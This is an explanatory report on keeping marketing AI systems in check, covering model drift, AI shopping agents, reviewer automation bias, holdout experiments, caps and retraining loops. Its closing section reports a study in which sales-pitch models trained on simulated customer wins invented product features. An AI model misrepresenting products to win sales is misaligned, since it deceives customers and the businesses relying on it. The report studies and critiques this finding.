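Older internet customers remained less likely to leave, but customers with a medium-speed connection went from being more likely to leave at the start of 2006 to less likely a few months later. This reversal looks like concept drift. Only four of the 25 weights in the internet model were statistically significant in all four periods. Risselada thinks the most likely cause was a change in the market that the models did not include, such as growing price competition, but he did not test that explanation.

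Risselada recommends using a churn model for at most one period after the one it learned from, then reselecting the customer traits it uses and refitting their weights. This is more work than routine retraining. His evidence comes from two companies and is twenty years old. He also notes that Neslin and colleagues found in 2006 that churn models performed about as well in a second period as in the first. The two results are compatible if the decline starts after one period, but they rule out a general rule that marketing models decay within weeks.

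Models that follow the same customers over several years can account for some of this change, but they need historical customer data. Holtrop, Wieringa and colleagues point out in *No Future Without the Past?* that many companies now store less of this data because of privacy concerns.

Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2019), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, studied a related problem in two large field experiments with a retailer that wanted to send promotions to potential new customers. They used data from the first experiment to train seven machine-learning methods, each of which produced a policy for deciding who should get which promotion. In the second experiment, they tested the seven policies against treating everyone alike.

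With ideal training data, methods that modeled how customers respond did better than those that relied on the most similar past customers or sorted people into classes. But this advantage disappeared when the training data had problems, including input shift and concept drift. The researchers argue that the better methods make fuller use of the information in the data, so their performance drops more when that information gets worse. A shop that chooses the winner of a launch test may therefore be choosing the method most sensitive to change. However, this result only compares methods and doesn't show how fast a targeting model loses accuracy over time.

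### Gradual change and sudden shocks

The speed of a change affects how much a regular review can help. Suppose an audience changes by 1% a week. With a review every 13 weeks, it would change by about 13% between reviews. But staff who compare each week only with the one before may never notice the change, because consecutive weeks look alike. If 40% of the audience changes in one week, a quarterly review may come almost three months too late.

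The Covid-19 pandemic brought a sudden change of this kind in March 2020, when lockdowns closed shops across much of Europe. For an online clothes shop, the arrival of customers who had previously bought in person was an input shift. There was also concept drift, because regular customers no longer needed office clothes but the shop's records described them exactly as before.

A customer-value model like the one at ASOS would have been slow to learn about either change, even with daily retraining. A version fitted in March 2020 would have learned how customers' behaviour in the year to March 2019 related to their spending in the following year, almost all of it before the lockdowns. By March 2021, when England's shops were about to reopen, the training data would have contained a full year of pandemic spending, but paired with behaviour from before the pandemic. Somebody at the company would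 have had to decide how far to trust the forecasts during such a period.

The pandemic could also make a brand review out of date even if the advertisement stayed the same. A picture of a crowded party that a reviewer approved in February 2020 would have looked careless in April.

Apple's 2021 tracking limits, by contrast, mainly changed what advertisers could see of people's behaviour. When a phone user opted out of tracking, an advertiser could lose some facts about that person (part of x) and the link between an advertisement and a later purchase (the record of y). Continuous learning would not necessarily solve this. In the earlier invented example, a 2% conversion rate and a $40 target gave a bid of $0.80. If the system can now connect only 70% of the sales to a click, it measures a conversion rate of 1.4% and cuts the bid to $0.56. The dashboard looks normal because each recorded sale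 still costs $40. But the true cost per sale is $28, and the advertiser is losing auctions it would have been willing to win.

Meta worked on estimating the missing links to reduce this kind of error. An advertiser that relied only on its own bidding model would have had to compare its recorded conversions with the orders in its accounts. The people who still allowed tracking might also have differed from those who did not, in which case more data from the first group would not have corrected the model's predictions about the second.

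### AI agents as shoppers

Some shoppers in the audience may now be software. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, and other companies have built agents that can browse shops for customers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how such agents choose.

The researchers built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings in eight categories such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. In each trial, an AI model looked at the page and chose one product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages per category, randomly changing the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews so that they could measure the effect of each change.

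Their statistical model gives every product a score U, made up of its position, labels, price and other features. The chance that an agent chooses product j from the eight is:

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

As in the churn models, adding β multiplies the odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon's "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. That would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24%. The table gives the same calculation for other changes and models.

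| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product marked as an advertisement. Advertising could still pay if it bought a better position, because all three favoured the top row. Their column preferences differed, with GPT-4.1 strongly favouring the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect.

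The choices also changed between versions, so a seller can see customer behaviour change when a supplier updates a model the seller doesn't control. While the researchers were writing the paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly preferred products in the bottom row, but the release preferred those in the top row. Although the products on sale were the same, a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular, and one Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share.

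The models changed less when no new version was announced. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round, they found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly than before. This supports checking as soon as a widely used shopping model changes, with some routine checks in between because not every change is announced.

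Sellers can adapt to the agents, but the benefit may not last. In one test, researchers asked an AI model to rewrite a mousepad's description without inventing any features. Its share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the shopper, by 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4, and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all products and models, only a quarter of such rewrites had a significant effect. A description that tested well with one agent could therefore have little effect on another, or on the same agent after an upgrade.

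These were simulated purchases with a very general instruction. A real customer might name a budget or a brand, and when the researchers told the models that the customer was price-sensitive, they gave price much more weight. The models in the study are also more than a year old, so their particular preferences may no longer hold, but the finding that preferences changed between two versions is more durable.

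A shop also can't assume that AI agents behave like the people they represent. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared human shoppers with AI agents playing customers, both using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. The agents gave more uniformly positive accounts of the assistant than people did, which is a reason not to rely on simulated customers for a launch check. The agent and the person chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases, but that figure alone is weak evidence of how different the agents are, because two people choosing from Amazon's enormous range would also seldom agree.

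A marketing model may not know which visitors are agents. If people and agents look the same in its data, and agents make up a share a of visitors with description x, then:

P(y|x) = (1 − a) × P(y|x, person) + a × P(y|x, agent)

Suppose that people buy on 4% of visits and agents on 1% (again, invented figures). If the agents' share of visits grows from zero to a quarter, the conversion rate falls from 4% to 3.25%. Neither group's behavior has changed, but the fall counts as concept drift if the model can't tell the groups apart. If the shop could identify the agents, the same change would be an input shift, and the shop could score the two groups separately.

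### When the average hides a small group

A change can make a bias check out of date without reducing average sales. Imagine that an audit tests whether a targeting model finds likely buyers equally well in two groups. At launch it finds 80% in each, so the model passes. Some months later, these invented results come in:

| | Share of likely buyers | Found at launch | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
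| Group A | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| Group B | 5% | 80% | 61% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The overall rate is the same because 0.95 × 81% + 0.05 × 61% = 80%. Sales also hold steady if they follow the number of likely buyers the model finds. But group B now misses out on offers about twice as often as group A.

Separating the results by group would reveal this, but it might take months. If the shop has 200 likely buyers a month, only ten are in group B. The model would find about eight of them at launch and six later. Even a model that still found 80% would find six or fewer in about one month out of eight, so one bad month would be weak evidence of a decline. After five months the shop would have about 50 such buyers, and finding only 30 would be unlikely to be chance. Measuring a small group therefore takes longer records or larger samples than measuring the average. The shop also has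 to know who belongs to each group, and it may have good privacy reasons not to record that.

Vela and colleagues found that in a model of hospital waiting times, the weights on a patient's age and gender were positive, negative or close to zero, depending on when they trained it. They call this evolving bias, but they did not measure whether the predictions became less accurate for older patients or for either gender. The finding suggests that a model's treatment of a group can change, which is a reason to repeat a bias audit after retraining. It is weaker evidence that such audits usually fail.

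Brand checks have the same weakness. Suppose a fifth of the advertisements a generator writes for older customers are patronising. A reviewer who reads 300 of its advertisements, six of them for older customers, has about a one-in-four chance of seeing no patronising ones. If older customers then grow from 2% of the audience to 20%, the share of patronising advertisements rises from 0.4% to 4%, even though the generator hasn't changed. Sales may not fall if enough other customers keep buying. Reading 20 advertisements written for older customers would have reduced the chance of missing the problem to about 1%.

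## The case for experiments and fixed limits instead of constant watching

Reading 20 advertisements written for older customers helps only if the reviewer can recognise a patronising one. Research on automation suggests that people often miss faults of this kind, especially when they are rare. A third view is therefore that a company should limit in advance what an automated system can do and measure its effects at intervals, without depending on anybody to watch it in between.

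*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people supervising AI. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Continuous supervision mostly means staying on the loop, while supporters of experiments and fixed limits would move most people to the "over the loop" role.

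### How well people watch machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, points out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A marketing manager who copies each morning's cost per sale into a spreadsheet could easily do the same.

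Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. In the earlier bidding example, a manager who watched only the cost per sale would have seen it return to $40 and missed the lasting fall in sales.

Her paper makes an argument but includes no experiment. Dell'Acqua ran one in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check against the applicants' scores in an international skills survey. He randomly assigned the recruiters to get either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, had some practice with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

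The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI. The score also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, penalizing a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

| Advice | Decisions right | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
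| Always right | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent about 11 seconds less on each application and did slightly worse. Dell'Acqua concludes that good advice made them less attentive. The difference in time is clear, but the difference in results is borderline on the confidence-weighted score (p is about 0.05), and on plain right-or-wrong decisions a gap this size would appear by chance about half the time.

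I find another comparison in the same table more striking. Accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI would have made recruiters right 85% of the time, but those who used it were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters also overruled the perfect AI in about 15% of cases, although they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time. So people who check a machine can do harm by overruling it when it is right as well as by approving its mistakes, which is also an argument for leaving the automation alone.

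### Which errors people miss

Newer experiments show more clearly which errors get past a reviewer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, in which the researchers had planted errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Brand and legal reviews depend heavily on catching errors of this last kind. Most people would notice a misspelt product name, but an advertisement promising "free returns" looks normal even when returns are free only for members.

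Reviewers may also feel confident about work they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures they rated, they put their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, so the time reviewers take may be a better warning sign than their confidence.

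A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit a larger experiment. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested 577 people and found that they used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. The error rates in that experiment were 10%, 30% and 50%. Reviewers have far less reason to become suspicious of a system that fails once in 200 advertisements.

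Paying reviewers to be careful has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants the chance of a small bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, had more success in one of three experiments. Across the three, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give some wrong answers. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

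PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the experiment on incentives, in which a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. The design doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. If the feedback caused most of the improvement, the result would be hard to repeat in marketing, where a reviewer may not learn for weeks whether she was right.

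Expertise helps more reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks in their own field, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But experts can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%.

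None of these studies followed marketing staff through months of routine work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The evidence is strongest against asking someone to spot rare, plausible-looking faults in a long run of good output, and reviewing machine-written advertisements fits that description.

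### False alarms and random reviews

Bainbridge's answer to the half-hour limit was to let automatic alarms do the watching, but she added that too many flashing lights confuse the operator. It doesn't take many. Suppose a shop runs 200 automatic checks a day on its pipeline, and each one misfires 1% of the time when nothing is wrong:

200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day

That makes about 60 false alarms a month. If a real fault occurs once a month and always triggers an alarm, 60 of every 61 alarms are false, and staff who have investigated the first 40 for nothing have good reason to skip the next. The shop could reduce the false alarms to about one every five days by making each check ten times less likely to misfire. This would normally mean requiring a bigger change before an alarm sounds, so the checks would miss some of the smaller real faults.

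A random review has a different weakness. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 new advertisements are faulty and a reviewer reads 100 chosen at random. Each faulty advertisement has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To reach 95%, she would have to read more than 500 advertisements. Even if she finds nothing wrong in her 100, the full set could easily contain 50 faulty ones.

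The 40% chance also depends on her recognising every fault she reads. If she catches only 31%, like Beck's participants with rule errors, her chance of finding at least one drops to about 14%. Reading all 2,000 would not solve this, since she would still miss about seven of the ten. Medical records raise a similar problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material. Someone reading individual summaries could miss a problem that rare, even as the errors add up across many summaries.

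Random reviews are still useful for estimating how widespread a common problem is. If 10% of the advertisements were faulty, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some. For rare faults, a company does better to prevent the worst ones.

### What a holdout experiment measures

Even a perfectly attentive manager would miss some problems, because the numbers on her screen do not measure them. Most importantly, those numbers do not show whether the advertising causes any sales.

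A platform usually credits an ad with a sale when somebody sees or clicks it and then buys within a set period. But that person may have been about to buy anyway. For example, a regular customer types the shop's name into Google, clicks the ad because it is the first link, and orders a coat she had already chosen. Google can count this as a conversion, although the ad didn't cause the sale. If she had also seen an ad on Instagram that week, Meta may count the same sale.

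Better prediction can make the overcount worse, because a bidding model that learns from credited sales is rewarded for finding people who would have bought anyway. Olivia Kory of Haus suspected that Advantage+ was doing this.

A holdout experiment withholds marketing from a random group of people and compares their purchases with everyone else's. Because the group is random, the two groups should differ only by chance and in whether they received the marketing.

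Suppose a shop puts 100,000 people in each of two groups and spends £18,000 advertising to one of them. In that group 2,200 people buy, compared with 2,000 in the other, so the advertising caused about 200 sales. The platform reports 900 conversions, because 900 of the 2,200 buyers clicked or saw an advertisement first. By the platform's count each sale cost £20, but each sale the advertising caused cost £90. If the shop makes £30 on a sale before advertising costs, the campaign looks profitable on the dashboard but loses money.

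The shop has to compare everyone in the two groups, including people in the first group who never noticed an advertisement. If it compared the holdout group only with people who clicked, it would again be comparing average shoppers with keen ones. It should also count purchases from its own order records to avoid the tracking gaps that Apple's change created.

Someone in the holdout group who uses several devices may still see the ad on one of them. Regional experiments like Haus's largely avoid this problem, but their estimates are often less precise because there are far fewer regions than people and regions differ from one another.

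### How many people an experiment needs

Most advertising changes the behaviour of few people, and small effects take large groups to detect. For two equal groups with purchase rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the advertising did nothing, the test would wrongly report an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0411 / 0.000004, or about 80,600 people per group.

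The last column of the table assumes that 20,000 new people enter the experiment each week.

| Rise in purchase rate | People per group | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.4% | 21,000 | 2 |
| 2.0% to 2.2% | 81,000 | 8 |
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 | 32 |

An experiment needs roughly four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. A small shop could need most of a year to find out whether its advertising raises purchases by 5%.

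The experiment also reduces sales. If the advertising raises the rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, the shop loses about 160 purchases by withholding it from 80,600 people, although it saves what it would have spent on reaching them. Holding out only a tenth of the audience would reduce the loss to about 86 purchases, but the experiment would then need about 431,000 people in total and take about 22 weeks.

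Even a successful experiment gives an imprecise estimate. In the example with 100,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the number of extra sales runs from about 74 to 326, so each extra sale cost between about £55 and £243. This range shows that the platform's figure of £20 is wrong, but it is too wide to set a precise budget.

### Fixed limits and automatic stops

Unlike experiments, which measure what a system did, limits restrict what it can do next. The simplest limit is a spending cap. If a shop caps a campaign at £500 a day and checks it every Monday, it can waste at most £3,500 between checks. The cap works just as well overnight and at weekends. But it doesn't improve the advertising, and a campaign can waste its whole budget every day without exceeding the cap.

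For machine-written text, the equivalent is a list of approved claims. A lawyer might approve "free returns within 28 days" once, and software would then reject any advertisement that makes a promise about returns in different words. Platforms offer looser versions of this. A Microsoft Advertising employee writes in Search Engine Journal that Google and Microsoft both let advertisers exclude terms and fix particular headlines in place. Google also offers "message constraints", which Microsoft was still piloting in September 2026. Excluding a word doesn't exclude its meaning, so a shop that bans "guaranteed" may still run an advertisement promising that a zip "will never break".

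An expiry date deals more directly with launch checks going out of date. A brand review might approve an image for 90 days, or a bias audit might lapse when the supplier replaces the model. When the approval expires, the system stops using the image or model, or goes back to an older approved version, until somebody renews the approval. If everyone forgets about it, the system stays in a safe state instead of relying on the old check indefinitely.

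Automatic stops go further by pausing the system when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and an advertising campaign is much easier to stop than an aircraft in flight. A customer-service agent is harder to stop because customers still need answers, so people have to be ready to take over.

A stop needs a sensible threshold. Suppose the shop pauses the earlier campaign, which normally gets 1,000 clicks and 20 sales a day, after any day with ten sales or fewer. When nothing is wrong, this will happen on about 1% of days, or three or four times a year. If the true conversion rate halves, it will happen on 58% of days, and the chance of a pause within three days is about 93%. But if the rate falls only from 2% to 1.7%, it will happen on about one day in 20. This kind of stop suits sudden, large failures, and the shop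 would need longer records or an experiment to find slow ones.

### What experiments and limits miss

Supporters of continuous supervision can reply that the platform may change its model during an eight-week test. The result would then be an average over two systems, one of which no longer exists. Even without such a change, a holdout experiment describes only the weeks it covered. Advertising that brought in extra sales before Christmas may bring in none in February, when different people are shopping. A company that ran one experiment a year could also miss a reversal like the one among the internet customers in Risselada's study, which took only a few months.

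Rare harms are even harder to detect this way. If an advertisement seriously offends one customer in 10,000, a group of 80,600 contains about eight of them. Their lost purchases would go unnoticed among more than 1,700 others, and sales would be a poor measure of the harm anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concedes that the over-the-loop approach "scales and sees individual harm late". Complaints and direct review would reveal such harm sooner, even if reviewers missed a lot.

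Limits can also fail, as Meta's cost caps did in 2023. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself is not working, and the same question applies to a spending cap. Advertisers can test a cap on purpose, for example by setting a £5 cap on a small campaign and checking that the campaign stops. A shop that relies on the platform's own cap should also compare its bills with what it meant to spend, since the same software may both overspend and report the spending.

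A limit can become outdated even while the system obeys it. Suppose a shop makes £30 on each sale before advertising and sets its maximum advertising cost per sale at £20. If rising costs cut the £30 to £15, the shop should lower the limit. Until it does, the system can lose up to £5 on every sale while staying within the limit. Expiry dates have the same weakness. A 90-day approval for the crowded party picture, granted in February 2020, would have lasted until May, well into the lockdowns.

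The research on attention also allows a larger role for people than the third view sometimes does. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results, although practice may explain part of the gain. A company can give its reviewers similar feedback by rechecking some of their decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, a sign that people have stopped looking closely. Neither measure requires constant watching. A short, scheduled review by somebody who knows the product takes much less attention, and it can catch an offensive advertisement that no sales experiment would detect.

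## Does constant retraining solve the problem?

Retraining on newer data can repair a model when customers change, but it can't repair a fault in the data, the goal or the software around the model. Scheduled reviews are therefore still useful, even though the platforms' bidding models learn from new sales all the time, as supporters of leaving campaigns alone point out.

### What newer data can repair

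Yandex, the Russian search company, has measured how much accuracy an advertising model loses as it ages. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether a user will click an advertisement. A large model summarises each user's long history in advance, and a small one adds the latest events when an advertisement is about to appear. On search advertisements, the version Yandex chose for live use scored 11.7% better than the existing system on a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match actual clicks.

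The team then tested the large model with out-of-date parts. Five-day-old summaries reduced the improvement by 0.38 percentage points, while a six-month-old version of the model reduced it by 3.40 points. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than fresher summaries. That makes sense for Yandex, which recalculates the summaries at least once a week, but the test compared five days with six months. Per day of age, the old summaries reduced the improvement about four times as much as the old model did.

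An older paper, *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018), also found a significant gain from retraining a click model after only a month. The advertising company Taboola trained hundreds of models from scratch every day, each on the previous two weeks of data. According to *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction* (2022), starting each model from an earlier version instead raised revenue per thousand advertisements shown by more than 0.5%. Both of Taboola's methods used fresh data, so this result only compares ways of retraining.

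However, when a model learns mainly from the newest records, its knowledge of anything missing from them goes stale, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*. If a clothes shop updates its model on July's sales, the model learns nothing new about winter coats, and the errors appear when the coats come back. To address this, the researchers mix selected older examples into each update.

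In the University of Padua master's thesis *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) tested more directly whether retraining prevents degradation. Víquez Segura simulated thousands of launches of models that forecast weekly avocado sales in the US and daily taxi demand in New York. Each avocado model learned from 52 weeks of data, and two updates then each added 12 more weeks of data.

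On the avocado data, three of the four types of model still became less accurate in the weeks after each update. More data helped a linear model, but a random forest did worst after its second update. On the taxi data, errors were mostly steady with or without retraining, although the linear model got worse after its second update. Víquez Segura concludes that retraining partly solves the problem.

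Neither dataset comes from marketing, and the updates added new data without dropping old data, whereas Google's bidding models give recent data more weight. In a separate test in the thesis, most models left without updates for more than a year became less accurate with age. The retraining test shows that errors can keep growing between updates, but it doesn't measure how much error the updates prevented, because it did not run the original model over the same weeks as its updates.

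### When the recorded sales are wrong

All of these studies assume that the new records are accurate. Suppose a shop redesigns its checkout page, and the code that reports each purchase to the platform, called a tracking tag, starts counting every purchase twice. As in the earlier example, the true conversion rate is 2%, the target cost is $40 per sale, and the shop pays its full bid. These figures are invented.

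| | Predicted rate | Bid per click | True cost per sale | Cost per sale on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2% | $0.80 | $40 | $40 |
| Just after it | 2% | $0.80 | $40 | $20 |
| Partly relearned | 3% | $1.20 | $60 | $30 |
| Relearned | 4% | $1.60 | $80 | $40 |

At first the dashboard shows the cost of a sale falling by half. The model then learns the false rate of 4% and doubles its bid to $1.60. With 1,000 clicks, the shop pays $1,600 for 20 sales, but the platform records 40. The dashboard again shows the usual $40 per sale, while each sale really costs $80. Higher bids also win more auctions, so the shop probably buys more clicks at the inflated price.

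A frozen model would have gone on bidding $0.80, so here learning causes the loss, and faster learning causes it sooner. More generally, if the tag records k purchases for each real one, the true conversion rate is p and the target cost is T, then:

bid = k × p × T

true cost per sale = bid ÷ p = k × T

recorded cost per sale = bid ÷ (k × p) = T

The recorded cost always returns to the target, whatever the size of the error, so a manager who watches only that figure will never find the fault. Comparing the platform's count with the shop's own orders would reveal it within a day or so. The two counts rarely match exactly, but a ratio that suddenly doubles needs an explanation.

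Accurate records can also mislead a model. People click the advertisement at the top of a page partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on raw clicks will overrate the advertisements it has been placing there. Yandex's engineers gave their model the position of every past advertisement, then had it predict clicks as if each new advertisement would appear first. Together with a faster learning rate, this added 4.0 points to the model's improvement, more than any other training change they list. Retraining on more raw clicks would have repeated the error, because position affected the clicks in every new batch.

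### When the model shapes its own data

An advertisement that ranks first gets more clicks, and those clicks can keep it first. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative, in the paper's terms, when it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

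In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when a company uses that model. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

next θ = the settings with the lowest error on D(current θ)

Retraining has settled when it returns the model it started with, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if small changes in the model have only small effects on people's behaviour and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. They also show that a stable model may not be the most accurate one the company could have used.

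Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a version that is simple enough to work out by hand. Part of what a customer does is independent of the model (s), and the rest is proportional to the model's current prediction:

next prediction = s + β × current prediction

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each customer of a shop would spend £10 a month without any marketing. The shop spends 20p on marketing for every £1 of spending the model predicts, and that 20p brings in an extra 50p of sales, so β is 0.5. The launch model predicts £12.

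| | Predicted spending | Marketing cost | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | £12 | £2.40 | £16 |
| First retraining | £16 | £3.20 | £18 |
| Second retraining | £18 | £3.60 | £19 |
| Third retraining | £19 | £3.80 | £19.50 |
| Eventually | £20 | £4.00 | £20 |

The model ends up correctly predicting that customers will spend £20. But the shop now pays £4 for marketing that brings in £10 of sales. If it keeps 30p of every pound of sales before marketing costs, it earns £3 from those sales and loses £1 per customer every month. Retraining will not change this, because the forecasts have no error to correct. A holdout experiment would show that customers who get no marketing still spend £10.

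Hardt shows that the shop could also work this out from its own retraining history. The prediction rose by £4 at the first retraining and by £2 at the second, so β = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The spending that doesn't depend on the model is then £16 − 0.5 × £12 = £10. This works only if nothing else is changing, because a drifting market would also change the prediction, and the shop couldn't separate that effect from the model's influence.

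When β is 1 or more, the predictions in this example keep rising indefinitely, although in practice the shop's budget would limit them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect behaviour, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

Hardt's main result is more encouraging. If each retraining also includes a penalty on large predictions, the process can settle even when the model strongly affects behaviour. With β = 1.2 and a penalty that halves each new prediction, the forecast settles at £12.50 and actual spending at £25. The forecast is badly wrong, but the model still ranks customers correctly by what they would spend without marketing, as long as the marketing affects all of them equally. A shop that only needs to know whom to contact first might accept that, but a bidding model needs an accurate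 amount.

The result also assumes that no type of customer disappears from the data, and a bidding model can easily break this assumption. Suppose 2% of a group's clicks lead to a sale, but the shop stops advertising to any group whose recorded rate is below 1%. There is about a 13% chance that the group's first 100 clicks bring no sales. The shop then drops the group and can't discover its mistake, even if it retrains the model every hour. To avoid this, the shop has to keep spending a little on ads to people the model rates poorly. Meta's learning phase does some of this for new ad sets.

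### When the goal is wrong

A system with accurate records and a stable loop can still learn to do something its owner doesn't want. If a company rewards a text generator only for purchases, a false claim that sells earns the same reward as a true one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this kind of training makes sales pitches more deceptive.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

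The researchers tested the trained models on another 1,024 products. They counted how often each model's pitches beat those of its untrained version, and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

| | Contests won against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 50.1% | 1.43% |
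| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

In one example, neither the original description of a watch case nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned silicone, but a trained model's pitch promoted the case's "soft and flexible silicone material".

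The headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, is weaker than it sounds. The 6.3% is how far the share of contests won rose above an even 50% when Llama was trained on winners alone. The 14.0% is the relative increase in misleading pitches when Llama was trained on winners and comments. The rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and found the same rate before and after training in two of those checks.

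The tradeoff also looks poor for Qwen. When it trained on winning pitches, its share of misleading pitches rose from roughly nine to 15 in 1,024, but its pitches won hardly any more contests.

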